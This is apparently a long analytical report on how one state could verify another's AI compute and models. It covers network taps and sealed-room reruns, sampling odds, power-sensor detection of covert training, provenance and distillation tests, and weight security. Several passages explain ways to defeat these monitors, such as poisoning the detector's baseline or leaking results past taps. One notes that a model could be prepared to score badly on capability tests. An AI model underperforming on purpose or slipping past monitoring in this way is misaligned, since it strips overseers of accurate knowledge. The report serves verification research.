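If B agreed to use the scheme at its declared data centre, it would work like this:

1. Engineers put a network tap on every cable that connects a group of servers to the outside world. A user's question comes in through the tap, and the model's answer goes out through it.
2. The tap calculates hashes of all this traffic and sends them to A. A glass splitter in the cable gives B an identical copy, so B can confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
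3. B stores the traffic and keeps a list of what it was, such as which stretch of hashes belongs to which user's request.
4. Later, A picks some hashes at random. B has to bring the matching data to a sealed room inside its own data centre. If the data is missing or gives a different hash, B has failed the check.
5. The room contains at least three computers: one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each of them reruns the job with the model and settings that B declared.
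6. If the rerun gives the recorded output, B described the job truthfully. Software then checks whether the job was allowed, for example whether it used an approved model.
7. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the room releases a very short result to both governments.

Because the taps don't observe the chips at work, the scheme assumes that a secret job is of little use to B if the results can't leave the building. Guards, cameras and sensors therefore have to make sure there is no other way out.

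The cost depends partly on the size of each group of servers. A few hundred chips can form a group when they are serving users, because the bulky data stays inside the group and mostly text goes in and out. At 400 chips to a group, 20,000 chips would need 50 sets of taps. In a large training run, all the chips exchange huge amounts of data, so the engineers would have to enclose the whole cluster or tap much faster cables. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. For 20,000 chips at $30,000 each, those limits are $60 million and $6 million.

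Rerunning a job exactly is hard because AI chips round their results after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which may then change a word in the answer. Cankaya proposes that B record what determines the order, such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests that the chip handled together. While a model is serving users, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes almost no storage. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic this way for an open model with four billion parameters, 250 times smaller than the one in the invented case.

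### How many jobs to check

A doesn't have to rerun every job. If a share *p* of all jobs are violations and A checks *n* jobs at random, its chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose 1% of jobs are violations. Each check then has a 99% chance of picking a permitted job. The chance that 300 checks all pick permitted jobs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so A has about a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. The following table gives Cankaya's figures for other numbers of checks.

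| Jobs checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are violations | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are violations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of jobs. Three hundred checks work as well on a billion jobs as on a hundred thousand, so the sealed room can be small.

Sampling is good at detecting a large secret programme but poor at detecting a few important requests. If B's data centre handles a million requests a day and 100 of them come from officers planning an attack, A has only a 3% chance of finding one of those 100 on any given day with 300 checks. A would need about 100 days to have a 95% chance of finding one, and the attack might come sooner.

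The formula also assumes that A recognises every violation it checks. A request to plan deliveries to a hundred towns might be for a supermarket or for an army. If the software recognises only half of the violations it checks, the chance of catching at least one in 300 checks, at a 1% violation rate, falls from 95% to 78%.

Errors add up in the same way. If harmless faults make one rerun in a thousand fail to match, 300 checks a day will produce at least one false alarm on about a quarter of days. Cankaya worries that a cheater could pass off real violations as such faults, while a verifier that treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The draft calls for long testing to find the common causes of error, and for the two sides to agree beforehand how to investigate a mismatch.

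### Hidden sites, leaks and hardware that neither side trusts

Taps and sensors work only at sites the inspectors know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for such a tap that explicitly excludes undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and they hope human sources will reveal what this misses. A government that hid a data centre under the sea, for example, would probably have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building them, and the company's staff might talk. These methods would help somewhat if an agreement already existed and inspectors had tracked chips for years, but they don't help State A much now.

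B might fear that A would use the taps and the sealed room to steal its models. Under Cankaya's scheme, only hashes leave the data centre during normal operation, and the data that A challenges stays in the building. This protection is strong but imperfect, because A could rig its computer in the sealed room to give a different result from the others, and the failed check would pass A one bit of information. The two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data it used, could eventually remove the need for the room. They remain slow. One A100, an older Nvidia chip, took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, so 300 proofs would take it almost three days. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as long for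 a model 100 times larger, which is slightly bigger than B's.

Information can also leak the other way, if B smuggles results past the tap by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers can realistically hold such leaks below about a thousand bits per second, but not stop them. At that rate, the two terabytes of weights in the invented case would take more than 500 years to leak, but a ten-page battle plan would take a few minutes.

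More fundamentally, neither government can be sure what is inside a modern chip. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing how it treats the silicon. This leaves the layout intact and is almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

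Cankaya proposes that each government bring its own computer, instead of both relying on a single chip they trust. The cables are arranged so that each side can see everything the other's machine sends. The two sides need to jointly inspect only simple parts, such as the splitters, which are fused glass fibres. This seems more likely to work than relying on a perfect chip, because a false result would have to get past computers from different suppliers. It still fails if those computers share a flaw.

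### Tests in 2026 and the time still needed

The complete scheme is still only a proposal, but researchers have begun to test parts of it. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. He trained a detector only on recordings of permitted activity, in which the chip was either running a model for users or idle. The detector then had to flag anything that looked different.

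The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was training a model, even when Kimpson disguised the training with one of five methods. When he hid 188 short bursts of training among ordinary requests, the detector caught every one, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results are impressive, but Kimpson used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about 6,000 times smaller than B's. The experiment produced one false alarm, which is too few to estimate a rate reliably. But if each of 20,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 2,300 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raise one together, as would happen in a large training run, but Kimpson did not test this.

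Kimpson also found a way to defeat the detector. The inspectors have to record B's permitted work before they can recognise anything else, and B might secretly train a model while they do so. When he added 18 periods of training to the 340 he had used to set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training. It raised no extra false alarms, so the inspectors would have had no hint that anything was wrong.

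Other researchers have taught software to recognise training from labelled examples. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp achieved 97% accuracy with measurements of electrical current, and that Rahman and Tajdari achieved 98% across nine types of processor with readings that the chips report about themselves. A cloud operator might be able to collect similar readings from chips it rents out. Both methods did worse against some disguises that were new to the software. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43% when a light form of training was diluted with other work. Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to between 48% and 88%, although a second test brought it back to at least 98%.

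The tap is less advanced. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification for a device that could scale to data centres with 100,000 chips or more. They expect a demonstration version to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts.

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make the problem hard by assuming, for instance, that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Their proposal resembles Cankaya's, with simple verification hardware in each data centre and a jointly verified data centre for the sensitive calculations. They consider agreements to pool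 AI resources verifiable already.

The estimate depends heavily on a "serious effort", but Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They counted $4.1 million in grants during 2024 for research on one family of verification devices, which would buy fewer than 140 H100s. Experiments in 2026 show that researchers have started, but five years still looks optimistic unless governments spend far more.

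### Training or serving at the new site

If B let A attach sensors at the unannounced site, and they worked as well there as in Kimpson's laboratory, A could learn fairly quickly whether the chips were training a model, serving users or idle. Without B's help, A can observe only the site's heat and electricity use. A might get a hint from these about what the chips are doing, because public demand for a model usually rises and falls with the working day, while a long training run tends to draw power around the clock. B could make the two harder to tell apart by giving the chips other work at night.

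Idle chips would be the most informative finding, because A would expect them at a backup site, but they would not rule out a military reserve. Evidence of training would show that B was making or improving a model, which could be a coding assistant or a system for choosing targets. A would learn even less if the chips were serving users, because a company and an army would both use a finished model that way. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and serving too coarse to settle any of their four questions by itself.

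Telling a hospital's requests from an army's requires knowing who sent them or reading them. Software in the sealed room could read a sample and report only whether it breaks an agreed rule, but few armies would let a rival's computer read their plans, even under those conditions. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of work.

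B would have an easier task if the site really did serve businesses and B wanted to prove it. It could name the customers and let A check 300 requests at random. If all 300 came from named customers and looked like ordinary business, A could be 95% confident that at least 99% of the site's requests did too. The other 1% could still be work for the army, enough to occupy six of the site's 600 copies of the model full-time.

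## Tracing and identifying a moved checkpoint

The chips at State B's new site are only as useful as the models they run, so State A also wants to know whether a checkpoint was moved there and whose model it is. State A has much less evidence to work with than it had for the chips, because a checkpoint can be copied across the country before a shipment of chips has even set out.

### Checkpoint sizes and transfer times

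State B's weights, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link carrying ten billion bits a second could transfer them in about 27 minutes if it carried nothing else.

Training software needs more data than this to resume a run. If it uses Adam, the most widely used training method, it stores a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages that track recent adjustments to that weight. These three values take four bytes each, or 12 bytes per parameter. The two-byte weights and other working data can bring the total to about 16. B could also compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, though this usually makes the model's answers somewhat worse.

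| Contents of the file | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed weights, half a byte per parameter | 0.5 terabytes | 7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Weights, 2 bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | under 3 minutes |
| Data to resume training, 12 bytes per parameter | 12 terabytes | 2 hours 40 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Data to resume training, 16 bytes per parameter | 16 terabytes | about 3½ hours | 21 minutes |

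A site that only answers users' requests doesn't need the extra training data. If a checkpoint of 12 terabytes or more arrived, B might want to be able to continue the original training run there, or it might be keeping a backup, as a careful operator would, in case a fire at the declared data centre destroyed months of unfinished training. A two-terabyte checkpoint would suit a plan to run the model or adapt it with a little extra training. In either case, A would first have to know that the file was a checkpoint, because a hospital's archive of scans could be just as large and, once encrypted, would look the same in transit.

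### Why nobody can count the copies

Copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds it where it should be cannot tell from that whether another copy exists. Chips have serial numbers and come from a few factories, but any computer that can read a checkpoint can make an identical copy.

Suppose B shows A's inspectors the original checkpoint and a copy at the new site, and says that there are no others. The inspectors can confirm that these two exist but can't rule out a third, which could be on a drive in any safe in the country. B can erase a copy in front of them but can't prove that it was the last one. Any count of copies is therefore a minimum, and a strike on a single site could leave others intact.

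B can't run a copy without chips, though, and A can at least estimate how many chips B has. On the assumptions in the first section, one running copy of the model needs 32 chips. They would draw about 48 kilowatts, as much as 40 American homes, and would be very hard to find. By tracking chips, A can estimate how widely B could use a model, but it can't rule out small-scale use.

### What the sender, the receiver and an outsider can detect

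The sender is best placed to observe a transfer. The operator of B's declared data centre can log who opened the checkpoint file, how much data left the network and which address received it. If somebody stole the file by copying it, those logs might be the only trace, because the original would still be in place. But the sender can't see whether the recipient made further copies.

The receiver knows when the file arrived and how large it is, and can test what it does. But the receiver can't tell from the file whether the sender had permission to send it, or how many other people received a copy.

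State A sees the least. If its intelligence service had tapped the line between the two sites, it might notice a large encrypted transfer and could record its time, length and endpoints. Data centres routinely exchange backups of this size, so the transfer alone would be weak evidence that a checkpoint had moved. If a courier carried the drive, there would be no signal to intercept, and A would need an informant.

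A's position would be better if a company in A had sent the model, because A could then ask for the company's logs. A may also get another chance to identify the model's origin later, if the public can query B's model, because its answers carry traces of that origin.

### Confirming a transfer with matching hashes

B could prove, without showing anybody the weights, that it had sent a particular checkpoint from one monitored site to another. The method uses hashes (short codes calculated from data) and the recording of traffic at a site's edge, both described in the previous section.

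1. Before the transfer, the sending site divides the checkpoint into blocks of one megabyte, calculates a hash of each block and gives A the list. Two terabytes make two million blocks. At 32 bytes per hash, the list takes up only 64 megabytes.
2. The site sends the checkpoint, and a device at its edge records the hashes of the blocks that leave.
3. A device at the edge of the receiving site records the hashes of the blocks that arrive. Both devices have to work on unencrypted data, because encryption changes every hash.
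4. A compares the lists. If all the hashes match in the right order, the file that arrived is the one that B had committed itself to.

Two different blocks have about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of producing the same 32-byte hash by accident, so if the hashes match, the blocks are virtually certain to be identical. But a match doesn't show what the file contains, and B could have made the list of hashes from an old model or a collection of films. To rule this out, the computers in the sealed room described in the previous section would have to load the file and confirm that it produces the declared model's answers.

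The hashes would remain useful after the transfer. If B says the copy is a backup, A can ask B to recalculate the hashes a year later. If they haven't changed, nobody has trained that copy further, as A would expect of a backup. B could still have made another copy and used it in the same building, so A would also want to know whether the chips there had been running.

The method works only if both sites are monitored. If only the declared data centre had a recording device, A would know that the checkpoint had left, but not whether it arrived or who, if anyone, copied it on the way. If only the new site had one, A would know that a file had arrived but could not confirm where it came from. In the invented case, neither site has a device. Even if B agreed to install them tomorrow, they would not show what crossed the network last month. With devices at both sites, guards would still have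 to stop people from carrying drives in or out.

### Comparing two sets of weights

A hash matches only an exact copy. Further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so A needs another way to tell whether B's model descends from one it knows. Researchers published several tests of a model's origin, or provenance, in 2025 and 2026.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on models' random starting values to tell whether two models were trained separately. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small processing units. Their order has no meaning, and the starting values largely decide which unit ends up doing which job. Units in the same position therefore have no reason to resemble each other if two developers trained their models separately, but they will still match closely if one model is a retrained copy of the other.

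The test pairs each unit of one model with the most similar unit of the other and checks whether the paired units are in the same order in both models. With five units, two unrelated models would match perfectly by chance once in 120 attempts (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). With 20 units, the chance is about one in 2.4 billion billion. The test gives its result as a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated.

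Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models of the same design, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had tiny p-values, typically around 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number the software could store. One of the related models, Llemma, began as a copy of Meta's Llama 2, which its developers then trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third as many as Meta had used to train Llama 2.

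For unrelated models, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the tester can choose the false-alarm rate. A tester who treats every p-value below 1% as a match will wrongly match 1% of unrelated pairs. Related pairs have p-values so far below 1% that the threshold could be much stricter. The false-alarm rate is mathematically guaranteed, assuming ordinary training and an owner who has not altered the file to hide its origin.

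A more robust version of the test does not need those assumptions and can compare models of different designs. It also identified all the related pairs, and it still recognised a model after the researchers had retrained one of its layers from scratch. Its false-alarm rate is less certain because it was estimated from 141 unrelated pairs, without a mathematical proof. Those pairs are enough to show that the test works well in ordinary cases, but too few to show how often an extreme result would occur by chance.

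Other methods compare what happens inside two models when they process the same text. Training on the same data can make unrelated models look similar, which matters to State A because its developers and B's have probably trained on much of the same public internet. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives each model 250 fixed prompts that test its knowledge and compares the candidate words inside each model shortly before it answers. Models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48 for similarity, higher than the 0.39 for models that shared a parent. Correcting for differences in vocabulary narrowed the gap to 0.35 against 0.33, but the separately trained models still scored higher. By contrast, when Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts, their tests gave the kind of p-values expected of unrelated models.

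Compression also makes a model harder to recognize. Wu and colleagues found that a model compressed to half a byte per parameter scored 0.82 to 0.85 for similarity to its original, barely above the 0.81 scored by the most similar pair of different models.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the internal pattern that appears when it refuses a request. The method matched all 76 modified models to the correct family out of six. A test that picks the closest of six families will also assign a model from a seventh family to one of them, so the tester needs to check the size of the score as well as the ranking. The scores in this study were reassuring, since eight unrelated models had almost no similarity to one another. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models using only their weights. Broad statistics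 separated one developer's family from another's, and a closer comparison could distinguish related models trained on different amounts of data.

Even a perfect match would not prove theft, because two developers may have built on the same public model, as many companies have with Llama. Their models would then match without either having copied the other's work. A would therefore have to compare B's model with public models as well as with the one it suspects B of taking.

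### Testing a model from its answers

State B is unlikely to give A its weights, but it might offer its model to the public, and A could then query it. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give a suspect model and its possible parent the same random snippets of text and count how often they choose the same next token. Unrelated models often agree too, so the test also measures how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models that are clearly not its parents.

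Suppose B's model agrees with a model from A on 620 of 1,000 snippets and with the closest control on 480. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than one time in a billion. A poor choice of controls is a bigger danger than chance. If A's model and B's model both specialise in medicine and the controls don't, the two may agree only because they were trained on the same textbooks.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models and found 80% to 90% of the true descendants. Of the matches it reported, 5% to 10% were false. That share would probably rise if A tested models at random, because most of the models in the study were descendants of others. The largest model tested had four billion parameters, while B's has 250 times as many, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test.

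*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether one model derives from another, with a false-alarm rate that can be controlled exactly. Models memorise the last texts they trained on slightly better than the first. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the order should be unrelated to the probabilities an independent model assigns to the texts. If a suspect model assigns higher probability to the later texts than to the earlier ones, it almost certainly derives from the developer's model.

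Researchers tested more than 40 modified models with between one billion and 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the p-value was about one in 100 million or lower. The effect is faint, so the test needed 100,000 tokens of training text for one group of models and five million for the others. The test also revealed that a public model many researchers use appears to be mislabelled, because it seems to have been trained on a different version of its data from the one its documentation named.

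The same researchers also tried to identify a model from text alone. If A's agents obtained a page of the model's writing from the new site, a company in A could retrain the last part of its own model several times with the data in a different order, and check whether the page fits the original better than it fits the retrained versions. For 640 tokens (about a page) from a seven-billion-parameter model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but individual results varied widely. Heavy retraining of the suspect model can also hide the link. The test would require a lot of computing power, since the researchers repeated the final 1% or more of the original training.

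| Test | What the tester needs | Related models found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | All 69 related pairs | The tester sets the rate; proven only for unaltered models of the same design |
| *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* | Both models' internal activity | All 76 descendants | No rate given; eight unrelated models scored near zero |
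| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The suspect's answers and the original's training order | Strong evidence for all but six of more than 40 | The tester sets the rate exactly |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Both models' answers | 80–90% of descendants | 5–10% of reported matches |

These figures come mostly from small public models whose owners had no reason to disguise them, and simpler methods can fail badly on new cases. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test based on how many tokens a service counts in a prompt. The test was perfect on the models used to develop it, but on new models it could be applied to only half of the cases, where it found only half of the related pairs. *Stemma* (2026) presents a test that needs only ordinary text from the suspect model, but it assumes that the model's owner doesn't know the questions in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global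 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that provenance methods can be circumvented but are often still informative. That seems fair, so A should take a match more seriously than the lack of one.

In the invented case, A can use these tests only if B opens its model to the public or an informant brings out some of the text the model produced. A would also need a suspected original for comparison. If the checkpoint holds a model that B trained itself and never released, none of the tests would identify it.

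### What capability tests add

Provenance tests identify the models a checkpoint was derived from, while capability tests measure what it can do. State A needs both, because State B could retrain a harmless public model to break into computer networks, and a provenance test would identify only the harmless original.

If B agreed, the computers in the sealed room could test the model on problems in hacking or military planning and release only the score. The model's hash would then let A confirm that the file at the new site was the one it had tested. A high score would prove that the model had the ability, but a low score would be weaker evidence that it didn't, since A may have set the wrong problems or B may have prepared the model to do badly.

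Inspectors would also want to know if B later replaced the model with a better one. *KBF* (2026) presents a test that identifies which model an online service is running by probing the limits of what the model knows. The test raised no false alarms in 44 retests of unchanged models, though the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. *KBF* also compares 16 models with one another, treating each pair as a case in which a service had secretly replaced one model with the other. The test missed 13 of the 85 replacements that were upgrades and caught all 155 others. The missed upgrades matter to State A because it would worry most about a model that was better than B had declared.

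A can test B's public models without any agreement. If their scores rise sharply over three months while B's known computing power stays the same, B may have made a discovery, rented chips abroad, stolen a model or trained its own on another model's answers.

### Detecting distillation

Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model, meaning one trained on another model's answers, as independent of its teacher, because its weights started from their own random numbers. Their test can therefore help tell theft from distillation. If B's weights match those of a model that A's company never released, and the two models share no public ancestor, somebody has probably copied the file. If they don't match, B may have distilled the model or done the work itself.

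*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for distillation directly. One author works at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the subject. The method runs a suspected student and an earlier version of it on answers written by several possible teachers, and measures each model's surprisal, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. A teacher's score is the earlier version's surprisal minus the student's. If the student has learned from a teacher, its surprisal on that teacher's answers should have fallen sharply.

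For example, suppose the earlier version's surprise at teacher X's answers is 1.10 and the later version's is 0.80. Teacher X's score is the drop, 0.30. If the next-best teacher scores 0.08, X leads by 0.22. The researchers report distillation only if the lead is clearly above a threshold (0.176 in one of their trials) and two different sets of questions point to the same teacher.

The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students that the researchers themselves had trained. In one experiment, 32 examples from the teacher were enough. The method was less reliable at deciding whether distillation had happened at all. When the researchers had set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, it raised no false alarms in 19 trials with the true teacher removed. When the teacher was new to the method, it raised five false alarms, and its overall accuracy fell from 83% to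 60.5%.

The test detected six of seven models whose developers had openly distilled them from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and raised no false alarms. But when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, they could not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven. Many American companies hide their models' reasoning from users, so an outside investigator may be unable to run the test on those models. The companies have the full reasoning and could try the test privately.

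Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to DeepSeek-R1 itself. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers. The researchers call such results preliminary, partly because many of the candidates may have learned from one another.

### The American accusations and the Chinese reply

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. Their summary does not accuse anyone of stealing weights.

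According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At 1,000 tokens per exchange and about four bytes per token, the exchanges would total 64 gigabytes of text, about 3% of the size of the weights in the hypothetical case. State A would be very unlikely to notice such traffic from outside.

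A provider can notice when someone is siphoning capabilities from its model, because it sees the accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs, including accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limit almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. A business that has automated its work might show some of these signs too. The provider also has to work out who is behind an account, and the public can't check how it did so.

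Some of the agencies' dates conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, so neither can have helped to train the original R1. They may have contributed to later DeepSeek models, and the error doesn't refute the wider accusation, but State A would want to see the evidence behind such a list before acting on it.

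China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral, common technique. The ministry added that some American companies have disclosed that they distilled Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private commercial interests.

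Most of this reply defends distillation in general and does not address the more specific complaint about fraudulent accounts. The foreign ministry offered a different explanation for China's progress. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributing it to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". Both governments could be partly right, since a company can distil a rival's model and also have excellent engineers.

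US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the accusation that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. AP's report of the remark includes no evidence for it. A student model that learns from several teacher models and then trains further on its own could outperform all of them, so State A could not rule out distillation just because State B's model had become better than its own.

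### Stolen weights and RAND's security levels

Much less is publicly known about weight theft. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. This is only modestly reassuring, because a skilled thief would leave the original weights untouched, so the owner might never notice the theft, and a company that did notice might not announce it.

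A can also ask how hard the theft would have been. In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published a scale with five levels of security for model weights. Each level describes the most capable attacker that a company could probably keep out:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers who take easy opportunities
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the leading state intelligence services
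5. the top-priority operations of the most capable states

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders (the third level), while others have made no public commitment. Keeping out the most capable states is much harder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls it one of the hardest problems in AI security and warns that a theft could erase years of a country's lead.

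If a company in A had reached only the third level, A could not rule out theft by B's intelligence service, but this would show only that theft was possible. Based on public evidence, distillation is the more likely explanation for a sudden gain, because providers have reported detecting it repeatedly and nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights.

The timing and the kind of ability could change that judgement. To distil a model, B's companies need access to its answers and time to train on them. If B suddenly had a model that matched one A's company had never released, distillation would be an unlikely explanation. B might still have made the same advance independently, so A's company should check its access logs and, if it could obtain B's weights, compare them with its own. A match would show that B had a copy, but not how B got it. B's intelligence service could have stolen it,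 or one of B's companies could have bought it from a criminal without the government's knowledge.

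## Judging whether a movement is hostile preparation

State A may have found the new site, learned that its chips are running and obtained some evidence that a checkpoint went there too. (The sections from "Finding chips that have moved" to "Tracing and identifying a moved checkpoint" describe how.) It still doesn't know why State B moved them. To judge that, A has to compare how likely this evidence would be if B were preparing an attack with how likely it would be if B were not.

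### Distinguishability and integration

Judging whether a movement is hostile preparation is easier for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and asked why governments managed to agree limits on some but not others. They scored each technology on two properties.

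Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the two versions look different, whether makers develop them differently, whether users deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Battleships are easy to distinguish because they have large guns and heavy armour that no cargo ship carries. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could therefore work without inspectors.

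Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It affects how much a state reveals by admitting inspectors. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the host's tanks or financial system, but inspecting a technology that every ministry and company uses may reveal a great deal about all of them.

When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is also highly integrated into the military and the civilian economy, states need close inspection to detect cheating but find such inspection too risky to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" of arms control.

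Satellites moved into the "dead zone" during the Cold War, when civilian and military uses became hard to tell apart and inspections risked revealing too much. In the 1960s American officials were confident that their own intelligence could identify an orbiting weapon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contained no provisions for inspecting satellites. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the two superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the Shuttle was civilian, but struggled to propose a way to verify this. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

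Long-range missiles, by contrast, became easier to distinguish from space rockets. Talks on a missile freeze failed in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. By the early 1970s, its missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while its space rockets still took off from pads above ground. American analysts could now tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Both sides had built silos to help their missiles survive an attack, not to help the negotiators.

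### Chips, compute and checkpoints in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe left microprocessors out of their data because a processor is only a component of a weapon, so applying their scheme to AI chips goes beyond that data. They did, however, expect most of the technologies they left out to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They later placed AI itself in the dead zone in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

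The following table applies their properties to the three things that B might transfer.

| | AI chips | Rented compute | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A hospital and an army can use the same processor | Nothing moves, and outsiders see an ordinary data centre | A file of numbers that nobody can read once it is encrypted |
| Development | The same factories make both | The same data centres supply both | The same training, perhaps with some military material added at the end |
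| Deployment | The site, guards and staff may differ | The customer may differ | An army may keep its copy on a closed network |
| Conversion | As long as it takes to load another model | As long as it takes another customer to log in | Some further training, or only different requests |
| Integration | Very high | Very high | High for a general model, low for a specialised one |

Only deployment gives A much evidence of whether a movement is hostile preparation. A bank and a military command centre will probably differ in who runs the chips, which networks the chips connect to and whom they serve. A specialised checkpoint is a partial exception. If B had trained a model only to find submarines, A could discover this by testing the model, but would need access to it first.

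Vaynman and Volpe warn in a 2025 chapter that armies could convert civilian AI systems to military use in hours, whereas converting older technologies took months. If the new site runs a general-purpose model, B may not have to convert anything.

Governments could make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies require military AI to run on separate hardware or isolated networks, or to carry a digital watermark. This would help A recognise the systems that B admits are military, but B would leave the watermark off any system it wanted to keep secret. Vaynman and Volpe rely on audits to prevent this, and accept that the scheme would fail if cheating could bring a large or lasting advantage.

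A wants to separate hostile uses from defensive ones, but even a perfect watermark would only separate military uses from civilian ones. An army can use the same model to plan an invasion or to prepare a defense against one.

### How far one piece of evidence should move a judgement

A can still weigh the evidence it has. The strength of a piece of evidence for one explanation over another is its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the second is true. Suppose army officers would take over a site like B's in 80% of hostile cases and 20% of innocent ones. A takeover would then have a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 20, or 4, in favour of hostile preparation.

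A also needs a starting estimate of how likely hostile preparation was before the officers arrived. Suppose it is 2%. Out of 10,000 movements like this one, 200 would be hostile and 9,800 innocent. Officers would arrive in 160 of the hostile cases and 1,960 of the innocent ones, so only 160 of the 2,120 cases with officers, about 7.5%, would be hostile. Officers are four times as likely to arrive when a movement is hostile, but innocent movements are so much more common that B's is still very probably innocent.

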